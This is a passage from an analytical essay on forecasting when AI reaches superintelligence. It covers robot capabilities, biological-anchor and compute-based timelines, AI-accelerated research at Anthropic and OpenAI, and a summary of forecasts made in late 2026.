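In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to predict that AI would automate abstract mathematics, software engineering and digital art relatively early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. The forecast held up well over the next two years, but the evolutionary theory may not be the reason. Mathematics and software also have many written examples and automatic ways to check an answer, which could also explain the early progress. Epoch AI's results fit the theory less well, because people are still better than AI at choosing a key finding, which is as recent a skill as proving a theorem. Erdil allows for such cases by counting training data as a second factor.

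### What robots can do, and at what price

Driving suggests that seeing is no longer the main obstacle for machines. In 2025 researchers at Waymo reported that the company's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The comparison was with ordinary drivers, not the best ones, and the cars have laser and radar sensors that people lack. Still, they handled crowded streets. Driving requires only a few controls, whereas a hand has many joints and has to adjust its grip as things bend, slip or tear.

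Robots have approached human speed in some narrow manual tasks. In June 2025, the company Figure reported that its humanoid robot took about four seconds to pick up a package and turn its barcode towards a scanner, and that it oriented the barcode correctly about 95% of the time. At those rates, one robot would handle about 900 packages an hour, and about 45 of them would need correcting.

Robots for more varied jobs were still in trials in 2026. Abdullahi (2026), in *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, reports that Meta was testing robots for data centre maintenance, from swapping cables to restarting servers. A data centre is a favourable place to start because the owner controls the layout and the equipment comes in standard shapes, whereas a plumber finds different pipes in every house.

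The price of household robots may be less of a barrier than it seems. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. If a cleaner charges $25 an hour, $499 buys about 20 hours of cleaning. A robot working at a third of the cleaner's speed would do as much in 60 hours a month, or two hours a day. Most owners wouldn't mind, since the robot could work while they were out. But it would cost more than the cleaner if it broke things or needed someone to watch it.

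### Why the remaining leads exist

There are several possible explanations for a human lead, and each predicts something different about how long it will last.

| Explanation | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little effort so far | The lead shrinks soon after developers start work on the task | ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 |
| Missing training data | The lead lasts until someone collects examples or machines learn from fewer | An organisation's own style; handling soft objects |
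| Lack of a suitable body | A person who controls the same robot remotely also fails | Work that needs a very fine sense of touch |
| A limit of machines | The lead survives more effort, data and computing power, across different designs | No clear case |

Humans held many of the leads they have since lost because little effort had gone into improving AI at those tasks, and the same may be true of some leads that remain. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's tasks than Fable 5.1 had three weeks earlier. If Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same, that jump is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. But GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, so newer models don't automatically improve at this work.

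Missing data better explains the human lead in skills that leave few records. The internet holds trillions of words but no comparable record of how much force a hand applies to a wet plate. Research judgement is also poorly recorded, because published papers usually leave out the rejected drafts and the reasons for rejecting them. If this explanation is right, companies can close some of the gaps by paying experts or robot operators to generate examples. People would keep their lead in rare tasks, where their ability to learn from little data matters most.

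Remote control makes it possible to test a robot's body separately from its software. 1X planned to have a person remotely operate its NEO robot for chores it couldn't yet do alone. If the operator succeeds, the robot's hands and cameras are good enough for the chore, but its software can't yet control them well enough. If the operator also fails, poor hardware becomes a more likely cause, though better software might still succeed because people aren't used to working through a robot's hands.

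KataGo's weakness to ring-shaped attacks, which survived three deliberate attempts to remove it, comes closest to evidence of a lasting limit on machines. But the researchers tested only a few methods, and human players show that a physical system can learn to see the danger. A lasting limit would have to apply to machines but not to brains, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a computer can in principle carry out whatever the brain computes. In practice, researchers can't distinguish a limit from a shortage of data until someone collects the data.

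### Would one lasting exception matter?

Taken literally, the claim that a superintelligence would excel at every cognitive task is false if people keep a lead at even one. But some human advantages aren't counterexamples because they don't come from greater skill. Erdil expects people to keep holding senior management jobs partly for social and legal reasons, whatever machines can do. Mollick will always start out knowing more than a machine about what bores him. A fair comparison would give the machine the same legal standing or information as the person.

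Physical work such as plumbing is partly cognitive because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, picking out objects in a cluttered scene and grasping things with five fingers take intelligence. A superintelligence need not have hands, but it should be able to control a good pair of robot hands at least as well as a person would.

A true exception would disprove the strict claim but might change little in practice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people can't sense electric fields in water or find their way by echoes as dolphins do, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. People build instruments to do these things for them. Similarly, a machine that was bad at plumbing could hire a plumber, or design houses whose pipes a clumsy robot could replace.

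A task that humans still do better or at lower cost would matter much more if other work depended on it and nothing could take its place. For example, if people remained better at choosing which AI experiments to run, the pace of AI progress would still depend partly on how fast they could decide, even if machines did all the programming and analysis.

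## What timelines to superintelligence assume

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. The simplest way to derive one from claims about the brain is to measure how far machines have to go, in orders of magnitude, and divide by how fast they improve:

years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Both numbers need a unit, such as operations per joule or training FLOP, and forecasters disagree about both the numbers and the unit.

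### Cannell's two decades

Jacob Cannell used this calculation in *Brain Efficiency* to ask how far hardware could improve after machines had matched the brain. Suppose the brain uses a million times as much energy as the practical limit requires. Hardware could then gain six orders of magnitude beyond the brain's level. Cannell put that at perhaps two decades of progress, which implies about 0.3 orders a year, or one doubling:

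6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 years

If the brain is within one order of magnitude of the limit, as he believes, only about three years of progress remain at one doubling per year. The timeline also depends on the rate of progress. If efficiency doubled every two years instead of every year, an improvement of six orders of magnitude would take 40 years.

Cannell believed that little room for improvement remains, so he inferred that human-level AI would become feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors per chip, because matching the brain would use up most of what ordinary chips can offer. He also expected progress past the human level to be slow. If six orders of magnitude of improvement remain instead, machines that design better machines might shorten the two decades considerably.

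The energy dispute left the size of the gap open, since it depends on which kind of computer is compared with the brain. Critics say the gap hardly matters because software can become more efficient on existing chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures software progress by how much less training computation a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Almost all the evidence suggests that this requirement falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. A threefold fall is 0.48 orders of magnitude and a tenfold fall is one, so if such rates lasted, software alone would supply six orders of magnitude in 6 to 13 years.

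Cannell's forecast of a slow rise works only if software, like hardware, is near its limit. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he argues that intelligence rests on one fairly simple learning method, which evolution found several times, and that ability depends on how much computation goes into training. That is hard to reconcile with the computation needed for a given ability falling severalfold each year, unless most of the fall comes from better data.

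### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most detailed forecast of this type. She used a four-step method to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

1. **Running the system.** Cotra started from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and added an order of magnitude, on the guess that engineers' designs would be less efficient than evolution's.
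2. **Training it with the methods of 2020.** She used six reference points, or "anchors". The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, about 30 years, makes 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor covers all the nervous systems in our ancestry and comes to about 10⁴¹. A genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Three more scale up existing neural networks to the size of a brain, and differ in how long the model has to act before it can tell whether it acted well.
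3. **Weighing the anchors.** Cotra gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 65% to the three neural-network anchors together, and 10% each to the genome and evolution. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of them would be enough.
4. **Paying for it.** She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better software would halve the requirement every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output.

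The fourth step applies the gap-and-rate model to the sum of three rates. Cheaper computation adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, better software about 0.12 and higher spending 0.15, for a total of 0.39. At that rate, a developer who was ten orders of magnitude short in 2025 would close the gap in about 26 years, in 2051. Cotra's median was around 2050, with 2040 on more aggressive assumptions and 2080 on more conservative ones. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

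Yudkowsky criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His main objection was that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the brain's total is a very poor guide to how much a machine would need. He compared the method to predicting human-level AI from the year engineers first built a computer that ran on 20 watts, roughly what the brain uses. He added that new methods change the requirement by large and unpredictable amounts rather than halving it smoothly every few years. A similar forecast by Moravec in 1988 had given a date of about 2010. Cotra's median was 30 years away, which matched an old joke that forecasts always put AI 30 years in the future.

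Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were most useful as bounds. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a developer with 10⁴¹ FLOP, the estimate of the computation evolution used, should probably be able to do so too. This is a fair defence of the claim that transformative AI will probably come this century, but it gives little support to the median of 2050, which came from the middle anchors.

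### How the anchors look in 2026

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less. These models, some of which advanced the frontier, used at most a hundred times Cotra's lifetime figure and at least 15 orders of magnitude less than her figure for evolution.

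That seems to vindicate the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%, but her anchors assumed the training methods of 2020. If better software has cut the compute required threefold a year since then, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020, or to 10³² if the cut was tenfold a year. Cotra assumed a gain of only four to eight times over those six years, so she underestimated software progress by very roughly two to five orders of magnitude. At her total rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, that error alone made her date about 5 to 14 years too late.

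Cannell's 2023 prediction has been more accurate. He estimated that the brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 years, and he expected human-level AI to need about as much training compute as GPT-4 and superintelligence to need far more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Today's leading models use roughly that much and can prove famous theorems, but none met Epoch AI's standard for staff on any task it tested.

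Yudkowsky was right that 2050 looked late and that software would keep changing how much computation was needed. But progress since 2021 came largely from scaling up neural networks, as Cotra assumed in her middle anchors, and a forecaster who tracked computation would have anticipated more of that progress than one who didn't. The method's structure has held up better than its dates, and forecasters still combine hardware, spending and software into a single quantity, "effective compute", and estimate when it will be large enough.

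### A cheaper method that nobody has found

All these forecasts assume that the computation needed for superintelligence is not yet available. Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom*, a 2025 essay series, that it already is. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and expects it to come from an undiscovered, more brain-like learning method, which he thinks could run on a single graphics card. He also thinks that very little research would be needed to get from a version that looked unimpressive to a superintelligent one.

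On this view, the growth of data centres is almost no help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because a single idea is missing, and nobody can measure progress towards an idea in orders of magnitude of compute.

The obvious objection is that nothing suggests anyone will find the idea soon. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for well over a century without finding its core learning algorithm, if it has one. Many people also expect superintelligence within a few years mainly because language models have succeeded, so someone who thinks those models will stall should, on the face of it, expect it later. One reply is that experiments at the right scale have become cheap. In 2025 a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, by some estimates roughly the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000, which thousands of groups can afford, and the price was falling fast.

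The person who made this reply in an online debate still gave only about a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years if progress with language models fizzled out. If the chance were the same every year, it would be 2.2%, and the median arrival date would be 31 years away. A constant chance is too simple an assumption, because AI systems can now help look for new methods. Still, the calculation shows how uncertain a forecast becomes under Byrnes's view. Human-level AI could arrive next year or in 2060, and we would have little evidence to help us choose between those dates.

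### When AI speeds up AI research

The rate in the gap-and-rate model need not stay constant. If AI systems do AI research, better systems will do it faster, as I. J. Good argued in 1965. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, worked out when this process would sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Quality here means how much work AI researchers get done on the same chips. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good, so the AI workforce gets through four times as much research a month. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last one, and so takes half as long. In general:

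time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2 ÷ 2^r

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 | 1.5 |

Progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software quality. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r would be about 1.2 when AI takes over the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of ordinary progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their range for r includes values well below 1, so by their estimates the acceleration might fade out.

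*Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, is the fullest case for scepticism. One of his arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

The chip example favors those who expect an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density (r was around 5), even though ideas became much harder to find. Diminishing returns would prevent an intelligence explosion only if ideas in AI software got harder to find considerably faster than they did in chips. That could well happen, since Bloom and colleagues found much lower returns in other fields, and r can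 fall as researchers use up the easy ideas. Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in ability, so even a real explosion in software might look modest from outside.

A second objection concerns the chips that researchers need for experiments. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* separates two quantities that people often confuse. A tenfold acceleration of research labour is as useful to a company as having its staff run ten times faster. Suppose that software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress and that the rest, mostly more hardware, goes no faster. Without any shortage of chips, overall progress speeds up by:

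0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6 times

If the shortage removes half of the software gain, the figure falls to 2.8. The post's guess is 3.2. Defenders of fast acceleration answer that automated researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. This would help with ideas that can be tested at small scale, but some succeed or fail only in a full training run.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

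Until recently, there was little evidence on this dispute. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises them. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

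Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Six years earlier, her median forecast for transformative AI was three decades away. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a major cause, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computation speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, even with no further help from AI.

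Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that researchers report in their own work. In informal polls at Anthropic, these reached 12-fold in October. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computation, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. He converts this into a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12 times. He thinks the truth is higher, though not by much. One reason to agree that it is higher is that GPT-5.2 was already some help, so comparing newer models with it leaves out part of the speed-up from AI.

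The acceleration could also have come from a new training method, which would give a one-off gain that does not compound. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time companies adopted reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and learn to do so by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show a speed-up around then. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), points out that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had its own in late 2025, also about twofold. If AI assistance had caused the second speed-up on top of the first, one would expect some company to have sped up twice.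 Each did so only once, which suggests that Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later.

### OpenAI's loss record

Two weeks later, OpenAI published more evidence of acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss, meaning the loss before any later training, of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws predict a slowdown.

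In the gap-and-rate model, the timeline depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the recent rate, about three years at the old rate, and a little over a year at the average rate since GPT-3.5.

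Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, and the average rate is a better guide than the rate over the last nine months. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

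The steep fall also does not show up in every measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability kept to their earlier trends while loss departed from its own. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which a test of predicting one token at a time cannot detect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own record in reply and stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Forecasts based on loss could therefore put superintelligence too late. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

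### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Published dates often refer to different events. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, uses three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
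- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The third is close to superintelligence but requires less, because a system can outperform every expert without being far better than all of them.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines only slightly. After METR's assessment appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the dates forward sharply. All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

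The forecasters' methods give broadly similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but they are not independent, because most of them extend the same recent acceleration, much of it measured at one company. The forecasters read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, and they could not reach a firm conclusion about why it went wrong. The model may need a shorter timeline or a different structure.

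Others changed their timelines less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who has long stressed how much data AI needs, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli notes that METR examined only the automation of AI research, so its findings are not evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly master all other work. He finds it plausible that tasks without clear answers would delay that mastery, but takes no firm position.

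| Source and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2 April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Cotra, 6 November | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a naive extrapolation, if acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
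| Mowshowitz, 18 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Tadepalli, 22 November | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 |

These views come from people who write about AI timelines, and they may expect faster progress than most experts. The wording of a question can also shift the forecast date by decades. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation instead of every task, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116.

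Most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. These results are a reason to distrust long timelines justified by the failure of earlier short ones. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the predictions Todd scored concerned smaller advances.

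### Which premise moves which date

The effects below assume that the other premises stay as they are.

| Premise | Forecasts that depend on it | Effect on the date if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency | Cannell's slow rise past the human level | Earlier, because better chips have more to offer |
| The brain's computation is a guide to what AI needs | Cotra's in 2020; Cannell's prediction about GPT-4's level of training | Either way |
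| Software halves the training requirement only every two to three years | Cotra's in 2020 | Earlier if software improves faster, as it has; later if it stalls |
| Language models can be developed into superhuman AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues; Mowshowitz | Later, unless someone finds a method like the one Byrnes describes |
| A far cheaper, brain-like method exists and someone will find it | Byrnes's | Later for Byrnes; no change for forecasts from current trends |
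| Each doubling of research effort more than doubles software quality | Davidson's fast scenarios; superintelligence soon after AI takes over research | Later |
| A shortage of chips for experiments will not hold research back much | The same forecasts | Later |
| AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, and the effect will compound | Cotra's extrapolation; in large part, Lifland and colleagues | Later |
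| OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate | Transformative abilities within about six months at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 | Later, unless reinforcement learning makes up the difference |
| Skill at AI research carries over to nearly all other tasks | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | Later for superintelligence; no change for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
| Nobody deliberately slows AI development | Lifland and colleagues, explicitly; most others, tacitly | Later |
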